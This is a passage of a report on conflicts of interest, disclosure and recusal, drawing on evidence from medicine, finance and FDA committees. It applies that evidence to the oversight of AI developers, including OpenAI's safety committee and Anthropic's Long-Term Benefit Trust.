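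Other experiments found little reaction to disclosure. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they thought a fictional drug trial was, even though many were critical of the industry. Psychiatrists who received company money or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. John and colleagues suspect that such experiments, if anything, overstate the effect of disclosure. Participants often read several summaries in a row, which makes the disclosures stand out, and doctors know they are supposed to distrust industry funding.

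Citations show how researchers respond to disclosures outside an experiment. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (2023), Leuz, Malani and colleagues examined more than 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles with a declared conflict had over two and a half times as many citations as those whose authors declared none. This gap does not mean that readers liked the conflicts, because drug companies tend to work with stronger researchers, whose articles would attract more citations anyway.

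To separate the two effects, Leuz and colleagues used the stricter disclosure rules that many journals introduced around 2001 and 2002. Some authors then disclosed a tie for the first time in a new article. The researchers tracked citations to an earlier article by each of these authors and compared them with citations to an article of the same age by a similar author who had not disclosed a tie. Citations to the earlier article fell by up to 7%. Its quality had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that other researchers had learned of the tie and trusted the author less.

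The fall was larger for review articles, which depend more on the author's judgement than reports of original research do. These readers seem to have discounted more where there was more room for bias, unlike the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment. But eminent researchers lost fewer citations than little-known ones. If people treat AI experts the same way, they will discount the advice of the best-known experts least, and those experts may also have the most influence. The fall in citations shows that readers reacted, but nobody knows whether 7% was too little or too much.

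### How investors treat conflicted analysts

Stock analysts publish recommendations on a scale that usually runs from "strong buy" to "strong sell". An analyst is "affiliated" if the analyst's firm also underwrites securities for the company being rated, meaning that the firm is paid to sell the company's new shares or bonds. The firm wants more of that business, so an affiliated analyst has a reason to rate the company favorably. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, asked whether investors take this incentive into account.

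In an earlier version of this research, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) matched recommendations to trades on the New York Stock Exchange, mainly from 1994 to 2001. They used the size of a trade to guess who had made it, counting trades under $20,000 as those of individuals and trades over $50,000 as those of institutions such as pension funds. More than 95% of recommendations were to buy or hold. Affiliated analysts were more positive, with an average rating of about 4 out of 5 or higher, compared with 3.76 for other analysts.

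Large investors read the ratings as if each were one step lower. They bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after a "buy" and holding after a "hold", and they treated positive ratings from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike.

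Over a year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' recommendations literally trailed the market by 17.8%, compared with 4.5% for one that followed other analysts. Part of that difference may reflect the kinds of company involved, because the gap was much smaller among companies that had recently issued shares. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) also found that large traders made money on their trades around analysts' recommendations, while small traders lost money.

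Relying on their own research may partly explain why large investors reacted less to analysts in general, but not why they reacted even less to affiliated ones. Small investors not only failed to look up which analysts were affiliated, but also failed to mark down ratings in general, even though analysts almost never said "sell".

Analysts also depended on access, much as outside evaluators of AI models do. Malmendier and Shanthikumar describe company managers who complained about low ratings and tended to "freeze out" analysts who did not give positive ones. Large investors could correct for the resulting optimism because it pushed almost every rating upward.

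### Payment registers and prescribing

Disclosure might also change the behaviour of the person whose ties are disclosed. Since 2013, American drug and device companies have had to report payments of more than $10 to doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Some states introduced their own disclosure laws earlier, so researchers could compare doctors affected by a new law with unaffected doctors in nearby states.

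The results vary widely. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues compared Maine, which passed a disclosure law in 2004, with two other New England states, according to Medical Economics. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims to study Massachusetts's 2009 law, and INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020) gives their effect sizes. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied the same law using retail prescriptions for 262 drugs. They found a fall of about 4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act* studied the national law by comparing states new to disclosure with two that already had it.

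| Law and study | Comparison group | Change in branded prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2004 (Medical Economics) | New Hampshire and Rhode Island | Little change |
| Massachusetts, 2009 (Guo and colleagues) | Doctors across the border in four neighbouring states | Statins down 46–54%, antidepressants 50–56%, antipsychotics 31–32% |
| Massachusetts, 2009 (Chao and Larkin) | Doctors in four other states | Down about 4% |
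| National, 2013 (*Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act*) | Border counties of Massachusetts and Vermont | New statin prescriptions down 7% |

The two estimates for Massachusetts differ about tenfold. Guo and colleagues studied three types of drug among one insurer's patients near the state border, while the 4% figure comes from doctors at academic medical centres. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Guo and colleagues also found that prescriptions for generic drugs fell by 25% to 33%, although makers of generics don't usually pay doctors. They suggest that doctors who felt watched diagnosed less freely. Alternatively, something besides the disclosure law may have been reducing prescriptions in Massachusetts. A fall of 4% to 7% is the safer estimate.

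Publishing the payments seems to have had less effect on the payments themselves. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) tracked payments related to 16 brands of diabetes drug, made to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. When the data went online, average monthly payments did not change significantly, and payments to the heaviest prescribers may have risen. But companies and doctors knew that publication was coming, so this comparison would miss any changes they made earlier.

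Companies still pay doctors a great deal. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the register, counted $3.33 billion in payments unrelated to research for 2024 (CMS, 2025). PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* reports a total of $3.92 billion for 2025. These totals can't show what companies would have paid without the register, but the payments have continued through twelve years of publicity.

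### Ties that people leave out

Disclosure can help only if people disclose. Researchers can check whether doctors do by comparing their declarations with Open Payments, where companies report what they paid them. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* made this comparison for 683 authors at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of an American surgical society. Of the 165 with significant payments, 83 had made a disclosure and 82 had declared nothing. Among the surgeons who disclosed significant ties, 37 had left out a payment from at least one company. The study's figure of 88% of authors disclosing properly includes the many who had nothing to disclose.

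A smaller study, *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, found that 37 of 73 authors with significant payments had declared nothing. Those payments averaged about $93,000, so the authors were not just leaving out small items such as meals. Disclosure was better in research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, where *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found that 77% of the 116 authors with relevant payments had declared all of them.

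Social media research may be a closer guide to AI oversight, because its authors often depend on large technology companies for data as well as money. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for recent funding, employment or joint work linking each article's authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% gave any sign of one. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the researchers thought the journal's rules covered.

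Some of the articles' editors and reviewers had industry ties too. Editors with a recent industry tie handled 35% of the articles for which Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties. About 30% of the reviewers who agreed to be named also had a recent industry tie. Some of them may have told the journal privately.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues define a tie broadly. Writing a paper with a Google employee counts, even if the later article is about Twitter, and some authors may honestly have thought such links did not matter. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who reported industry funding and declared no competing interests in the same article. It suggests that researchers often see their ties as irrelevant to their choices. Such authors are not hiding anything, but they will leave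 many ties off a form that covers only those they consider relevant.

In another respect, the 49% figure is probably too low. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with the public data, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared there. Technology companies have no equivalent of Open Payments. Outside the United States, registers of payments to doctors are often incomplete too. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that industry associations run most of them and that many let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, only an estimated 55% of payments appear under an individual's name.

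### When disclosure has worked

Readers have corrected best for conflicts of interest when they knew from experience how large the bias was. Large investors saw thousands of stock ratings on the same scale and could compare them with later share prices. The reviewers of emergency medicine papers knew their subject well, but expertise is not enough to correct for a conflict, because reviewers seldom learn whether one distorted a particular paper. An AI company's safety board could gain this experience by recording each evaluator's predictions about a model and checking them after its release.

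Readers also need another source to turn to. A researcher who distrusts one article can often cite another, but a reviewer has to judge the manuscript the editor sent. Experts without ties can be scarce. According to Leuz and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* once refused reviews or editorials by authors with relevant financial ties, but both later relaxed their rules because they struggled to find qualified authors. American drug regulators had similar trouble filling their advisory committees. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always had an industry tie.

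People may not use independent advice even when it is available. Analysts at firms that never underwrote securities gave the least inflated ratings, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar found no unusual trading by small investors after those analysts' recommendations.

Disclosure affected doctors who were able to change their behaviour. Chao and Larkin found that prescribing in Massachusetts began to fall before the state had released any data, so patients and hospital managers could not yet have reacted to the figures. Some doctors had apparently turned down payments or changed their prescribing to avoid looking biased, much as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers refused pay that created a conflict of interest when they knew they would have to disclose it. Most of the fall came from doctors who had prescribed a lot of branded drugs before the law.

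But the doctors who accepted the most from companies after the law showed no significant change, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Chao and Larkin suggest that outright bans on payments may be necessary for these doctors. An AI expert who has most of her savings in a developer's shares, or who hopes to work there, would have much more to give up than a doctor who turns down a free lunch.

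## Recusal: what it removes and what it leaves

An expert who will not give up a tie can still stay out of the decisions it affects. Recusal is easier for her than selling her shares, and readers don't have to work out how far to discount her views, as they do with disclosure. But recusal protects a decision only if someone notices the tie and rules that it matters, the expert gives up her influence as well as her vote, and her colleagues can judge the question without her.

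Some of the fullest records of recusal come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on matters such as whether to approve a new drug. The committees meet in public and often vote, though the agency makes the final decision. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how FDA staff decide who must be recused.

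### Spotting the tie

Before a meeting, each member fills in a form listing investments, jobs, contracts and grants linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. Staff check the form for conflicts of interest. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. Such a system can miss large conflicts, as with the surgeons who left large company payments off their conference declarations.

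The American Medical Association's *FDA Conflict of Interest* (2019) summarises a 2018 investigation which found that many FDA committee members had received money or other support from the maker of the drug under review, or from a key competitor, in the year before a meeting. The FDA had not made those ties public, although scholarly journals had.

The investigators also looked at payments to experts who had advised on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, and found that companies had often paid panel members or supported their research after the meeting. An expert cannot disclose a payment that nobody has yet offered, but may still expect companies to prefer hiring people who have been helpful. Someone who reviews an AI developer may similarly hope to work there later.

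Some members also get less scrutiny than others. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, who may be active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the agency has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists.

American federal judges work under a stricter rule. By law, they must step aside from a case if they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest, however small, in one of the parties. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 judges had broken this rule since 2010 by hearing 685 cases that involved companies in which they or their families held shares. Some judges blamed spelling mistakes in the lists of holdings that court software used to screen new cases. After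 the Journal contacted them, 56 judges told court clerks to notify the parties in 329 of the cases.

The count shows that people who know the rule, and have a reputation for fairness to protect, can still miss their own conflicts, though it doesn't show how many rulings the shares affected. Congress responded with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of 2022, which requires judges to report share trades within 45 days and the courts to publish judges' financial disclosures in a searchable online database. People with a case in court can now check a judge's holdings, but judges may still own individual shares, so someone has to spot each conflict. An AI safety board could give that job to its secretary, who would compare a register of members' ties with every agenda.

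### Deciding whether the tie counts

According to the American Medical Association, a financial link doesn't count under the federal recusal statute if it depends on other events. Hanna's shares in the developer she is reviewing would clearly count if the statute covered her. If she instead owned shares in the developer's chip supplier, a bad review would cost her money only if the developer then bought fewer chips, so the law might well let her take part.

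Even a direct financial interest may not lead to recusal. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), the FDA in the early 2000s automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company, but could allow people with smaller investments to take part. For a January 2025 meeting, the agency gave a waiver to a member of its painkiller committee who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms. It judged that the meeting needed the member's expertise, and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

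FDA staff also consider ties that raise a question of appearance, such as a job with one of the companies within the past year or a close relationship with someone involved. They can then issue an "appearance authorisation", which works much like a waiver. The FDA publishes its waivers but not these authorisations, because federal ethics rules generally keep the information confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which members needed one. GAO reports that the agency granted 123 of them between 2018 and 2024. Xu, Lurie and colleagues (2017) counted 201 across 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014.

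Outsiders also can't easily check whether the FDA treats similar ties alike. In 2019 it withdrew its published ten-step procedure for judging financial conflicts, and it had not replaced it by March 2026. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of how health bodies manage conflicts, found a similar gap in medical research, where few organisations gave explicit guidelines on when a financial relationship becomes a conflict of interest.

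Recusal has been much rarer than disclosure. Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. Members and voting consultants declared a financial conflict in 28% of their appearances, but recusals came to only about 1%. The rate varies by field. Between 2018 and 2024, the cancer drug committee recorded 57 recusals from 673 invitations (8%) and 24 waivers. The committees that review opioids recorded 15 recusals from 496 invitations (3%) over a similar period. These later figures count people who were invited but stayed away, so they are not directly comparable with the 1%.

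Recusal rules can also cover non-financial ties. The National Academies' report on FDA committees, in its chapter *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, treats "intellectual bias", such as a member's firm prior conviction, as separate from financial conflict. The FDA cannot grant a waiver when a member's own scientific work is involved. The *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society* go further, barring members from voting if they wrote a paper on which the guidelines rely. Under such a rule, an AI researcher could not vote on a safety case that rested on a test she had designed, even if she had never owned shares in the developer.

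### Leaving the discussion as well as the vote

The Japanese rule keeps members with a conflict out of the vote but doesn't cover the discussion before it. Even a committee that excludes someone from both may still hear from them. Lurie and colleagues found an FDA committee member who had to step aside because he had invented a competing product. He then disclosed this and gave a presentation in the public part of the same meeting, where he could still try to persuade the voting members.

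An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a panel of seven members, voting independently, decides by majority whether to approve the release of an AI model. Five members have no ties to the developer, and each would approve with probability 0.4. The other two have ties, and each would approve with probability 0.8.

If all seven vote, approval needs at least four votes. Both tied members approve with probability 0.64, and then two more votes are enough. Exactly one approves with probability 0.32, which leaves three to find, and neither approves with probability 0.04, which leaves four. The chance that at least two, three or four of the five untied members approve is 0.663, 0.317 and 0.087. The chance of approval is therefore

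0.64 × 0.663 + 0.32 × 0.317 + 0.04 × 0.087 = 0.53.

If the tied members leave before the discussion, approval needs three of the five remaining votes. When each remaining member has a 40% chance of voting to approve, the chance of approval is 32%. If the tied members argue their case first and raise each colleague's chance of voting to approve to 50%, the chance of approval rises to 50%, even if the tied members don't vote.

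| What happens on the invented panel | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| All seven members are untied | 29% |
| Tied members leave before the discussion | 32% |
| Tied members persuade the others, then abstain | 50% |
| Tied members vote without persuading anyone | 53% |
| Tied members persuade the others and vote | 69% |

If the tied members are persuasive, abstaining lowers the chance of approval from 69% to 50%. Leaving before the discussion lowers it by another 18 points. In this example, their arguments matter about as much as their votes because the arguments sway all five colleagues, though each only slightly. The top two rows differ by 3 points because chance plays a larger part in a smaller panel.

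The effect of recusal also depends on the voting rule. If approval always needs four votes, however many members take part, the remaining five will approve only 9% of the time. Each recusal then has the same effect as a vote against. A board therefore needs to decide in advance whether a majority means a majority of its seats or of the members eligible to vote.

A reviewer can also influence a decision well before the meeting. Suppose Hanna steps aside only on the day her organisation signs off its review of the power-grid risk. By then she may have chosen which attacks to test, written the first draft and told colleagues what she expects them to find. Her draft could anchor their judgement even if they know about her shares.

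To prevent this, her recusal would have to start when her employer assigns the work. She would not receive drafts or test results, and her team would report on this review to someone else. A written record of what she saw and when would let others check that she had followed these rules. These steps are easy for a large organisation but may be hard to carry out in a team of six people who share an office.

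Even complete recusal removes only the member's own influence. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found that public speakers with financial ties consistently gave more favourable testimony, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions when a drug's maker had flown a speaker to a meeting. An AI panel that excludes members with ties to a developer may still hear mostly from the developer's staff and people the developer has chosen.

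### How members with ties vote

If members with ties voted the same way as everyone else, recusal would have little bias to remove. Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings, 76 of which had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Members with a tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The paper describes this as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, but the figure compares individual votes and doesn't measure the effect on the outcome.

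To estimate that effect, the researchers removed the votes of everyone with a tie. This made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it didn't change the outcome of any meeting. Supporters of the FDA took the study as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. But the calculation leaves everyone else's vote as it was, so it would miss cases where members with ties persuaded their colleagues, as in the third row of the table.

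The votes of members with financial ties can decide an outcome. At a 2005 meeting, outside the study period, a committee voted on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Consultants to the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

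Lurie and colleagues found the clearest effect for ties to competitors. Members with such ties were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug under review, even though its approval could hurt the company they were tied to. Members with ties to the drug's own maker were 0.74 times as likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and could easily have been due to chance (0.39 to 1.39). The researchers suggest that people with ties to any drug company may tend to view the industry favourably.

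A larger study separated the kinds of tie more clearly. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who also studied Maine's disclosure law, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), she reports these odds of voting for the company whose product was under review, compared with members who had no ties:

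| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company under review | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Advisory board seat, only at the company under review | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If an untied member would approve with probability 0.4, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises this to about 0.50, and 4.97 raises it to about 0.77. On the invented panel of seven, two members with an ordinary exclusive tie would raise the chance of approval from 29% to about 35%, while two who sat on the company's advisory board would raise it to about 51%. A board that can handle only a few recusals would therefore do better to start with people who advise only the developer.

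The interests of members with ties to several companies may have partly cancelled out, so that they did not lean towards any one company. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who had received honoraria from both the company and its competitors were less likely to vote for the company than members with no ties. This is some reason to be less strict about an AI expert who has worked with many developers. But if Hanna held equal stakes in every leading developer, she would still profit from lenient evaluations of all of them. Comparing votes for one company's product with votes for another's would not reveal that bias.

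The consultancy ERG extended Lurie and colleagues' work for the FDA in 2009 and found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant tendency to vote against approval under a broader one. The 2026 systematic review calls the evidence on members' votes mixed.

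### Why these studies do not test recusal directly

These studies include only the members who stayed. The FDA had already excluded people whose ties it considered too serious, and some members had stepped aside on their own. If the screening worked, the remaining members would be less biased than the people it kept out. A weak link between ties and votes might mean that recusal was unnecessary, or that it had already removed the worst cases.

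The comparisons also assume that members with ties would vote like their colleagues if they had no ties. But a company may invite a scientist onto its advisory board because she already thinks well of its drug. She might then vote for the drug even if the company had never paid her, and recusal would remove an honest opinion. Members with ties may also have more expertise, since companies want to hire people who know the field. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) tries to separate these effects with a model that estimates both each FDA committee member's skill and the bias associated with their ties.

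A direct test would compare similar decisions made with and without recusal, preferably with the recused members chosen at random, and would need later evidence of which decisions were right. None of the studies of FDA committees described here does this, and direct evidence on recusal is much scarcer than evidence on disclosure. A laboratory version would be fairly easy to run. Groups could estimate the value of a jar of coins with a conflicted member who votes, who joins the discussion but abstains from the vote, or who never enters the room.

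The closest thing to a test of recusal came in 2007, when Congress limited how many waivers the FDA could grant to committee members with financial conflicts. Congress lifted the limit in 2012. In a working paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec found that the law had effectively excluded these members and that the committees' average expertise then fell sharply. According to the American Medical Association, they also found an unintended increase in votes for approval.

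One would expect the opposite if the excluded members had been pushing weak drugs through. Those members may have been better at spotting problems, or members with less expertise may have been more willing to defer to the company's case. But more votes for approval do not necessarily mean worse decisions, and the drugs under review or other FDA policies may have changed at the same time. The finding is good evidence that excluding members can reduce a committee's expertise, but weaker evidence about whether its decisions got worse.

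### Deciding without the member

A single recusal can leave a committee without the knowledge it most needs. In 2005, an FDA committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar could harm the heart and blood vessels. Lurie and colleagues report that no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. FDA staff may look for a replacement when a member steps aside, but GAO notes that they aren't required to.

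People disagree about how often replacements exist. The Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says* reports that an independent review commissioned by the FDA concluded that committees free of conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and might be impossible in some fields. The American Medical Association expected that granting even fewer waivers would probably leave more seats empty. The FDA reported 64 vacancies among 564 seats in 2017, though one article reported 218 vacancies among more than 600 seats.

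Lurie and colleagues did find that seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or less. PharmaVoice reports that the rate of conflicts on the national vaccine advisory committee fell from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, and on the FDA's vaccine committee from 11% to zero. So determined recruiting can keep conflicts low where a field has enough qualified people. But the best experts on the inner workings of a new AI model may all work for the company that built it, or have recently left.

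The US National Institutes of Health asks scientists to judge grant applications, some of which come from the reviewers' own area of research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) found that reviewers were better at judging the quality of projects in their own area but also more biased about them. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge was at least as large as the harm from their bias, so seeking impartial reviewers could make funding decisions worse.

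These reviewers' bias came from their personal preferences about research. Money might create a stronger bias without adding any knowledge. Hanna's years of work on power grids may make her a better judge of whether a model can attack a grid, but her shares don't. Divestment would remove her conflict and keep her knowledge in the review, while recusal removes both.

Li's comparison also concerns the quality of the projects chosen, but bias can do slower damage too. She told the American Economic Association that if a field looks like an "old boys club", students from minority groups or rural institutions may decide not to enter it. She also told Love in *When the Experts Are Biased* that researchers who expect biased reviewers may put less effort into their work. If people from a few developers dominate AI oversight, outsiders may similarly see little point in learning to do it.

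The best choice between an impartial reviewer and an informed one also depends on how many people share the decision. Suppose each reviewer scores a model's risk out of 10. If a reviewer's bias is *b* and the typical size (standard deviation) of their random error is *s*, the average of *n* independent reviewers has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

Adding reviewers reduces random error but not a bias they share. In another invented example, insiders score the risk one point too low on average and have a random error of 1, while outsiders have no bias but a random error of 1.5. A single insider has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 2.25 for a single outsider, so the insider is better. Averaging five scores reduces the expected squared error to 1.2 for insiders and 0.45 for outsiders, so the outsiders are much better.

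This advantage shrinks if the outsiders all misunderstand the technology in the same way, because a shared misunderstanding doesn't average out either. They may need to question an insider. The FDA can let a member with a conflict take part without voting, which preserves the expertise but also lets that member try to persuade the others. A panel could reduce that risk by having the insider answer factual questions in writing and then leave before the others discuss the decision.

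## Safety boards inside AI companies

The FDA can exclude a committee member with a conflict of interest from one meeting because the next will probably concern another company's drug. A safety board inside an AI developer oversees only that company, so almost every important decision affects the value of its shares. A member who owned shares and stepped aside each time would have almost no important decisions left to make. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore rely mostly on other protections, such as keeping the safety committee's chair off the company's main board or barring trustees from owning company stock.

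### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a business to pay for its research. Since October 2025 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. Directors of this type of company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's.

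When OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its leaders (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and both reviewed the 2025 restructuring. Their conditions for not objecting are now the main public rules for the committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

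- The committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
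- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

OpenAI's management still makes the ordinary release decisions. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group assesses each model's risks, and then Altman or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. It is less clear how often the committee must approve a release first, because as of November 2025 OpenAI had not published the 2024 document that defines the committee's powers.

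Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and three members of advocacy groups, treats the right of approval as the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. Robert Weissman, another critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. But outsiders would also see no sign of influence if a committee had privately talked management out of several risky releases.

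### One set of directors, two boards

The committee draws its members from the Foundation's board. In November 2025, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the committee's other members were all company directors. Such a director might approve a budget that counts on revenue from a new model and, days later, have to disregard that revenue when deciding whether to halt the model.

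California requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on these separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training can help a director who is confused about which role she is playing, but it is less likely to remove a bias she hasn't noticed, like the bias of the agents Moore and colleagues told to be impartial.

Having fewer directors serve on both the Foundation's and the company's boards would help more. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, counts toward the two because he attends company board meetings only as a non-voting observer. California's narrower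 version requires at least one "current" director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means as of October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and someone who was already a director then must leave the company's board.

Even a committee with no shared directors would belong to the Foundation, a charity that owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could make the committee favour speed over caution.

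The strength of that incentive depends on timing. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If a safety delay kept the price flat for the first year, the remaining 14 years would require about 17.9% a year, only slightly more. But if the price were at 9.8 times its starting value in year 15, postponing a single release might make the Foundation lose the whole warrant. Recusal would not help, because every Foundation director shares this tie.

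### What the public knows about Christiano's ties

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The Foundation's announcement also describes his work for the US government on testing AI models. It does not say whether he owns OpenAI shares or what the Foundation will pay him. His own statement explains why he joined and how large he thinks the risks are, but doesn't discuss his finances either.

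He may have no shares, but a reader who knows only about his old job can't tell whether delaying a release would cost him nothing or a large part of his savings. A one-sentence disclosure could settle the question, as it did when METR's founder said that she had sold her OpenAI shares.

In other respects, Christiano is the kind of member critics had asked for. Not For Private Gain called for a new director with safety expertise who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. That is some evidence that he will not simply take the company's side, though general worry about AI doesn't guarantee that he will be strict about a particular model built by former colleagues.

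### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees".

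Anthropic's trustees are barred from directly holding its stock. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, though they are paid. A ban on direct holdings is much stronger than disclosure, but trustees may still have some financial interest in the company. Unless other rules forbid it, a trustee could own shares in Amazon or Google, which both own stakes in Anthropic, or in a fund that buys Anthropic's stock.

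The trust has five seats. In October 2026 its other members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

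None of these people built their reputation in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees from outside the field have fewer ties to developers, but they may have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Danielle Li found the same trade-off between independence and expertise among reviewers of grant applications.

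The trust's powers are also mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. According to a Wall Street Journal report in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the trust can block important company decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. Both accounts could be right if the trust can veto a few major transactions but has no say in running the company. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit rule that the board must make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

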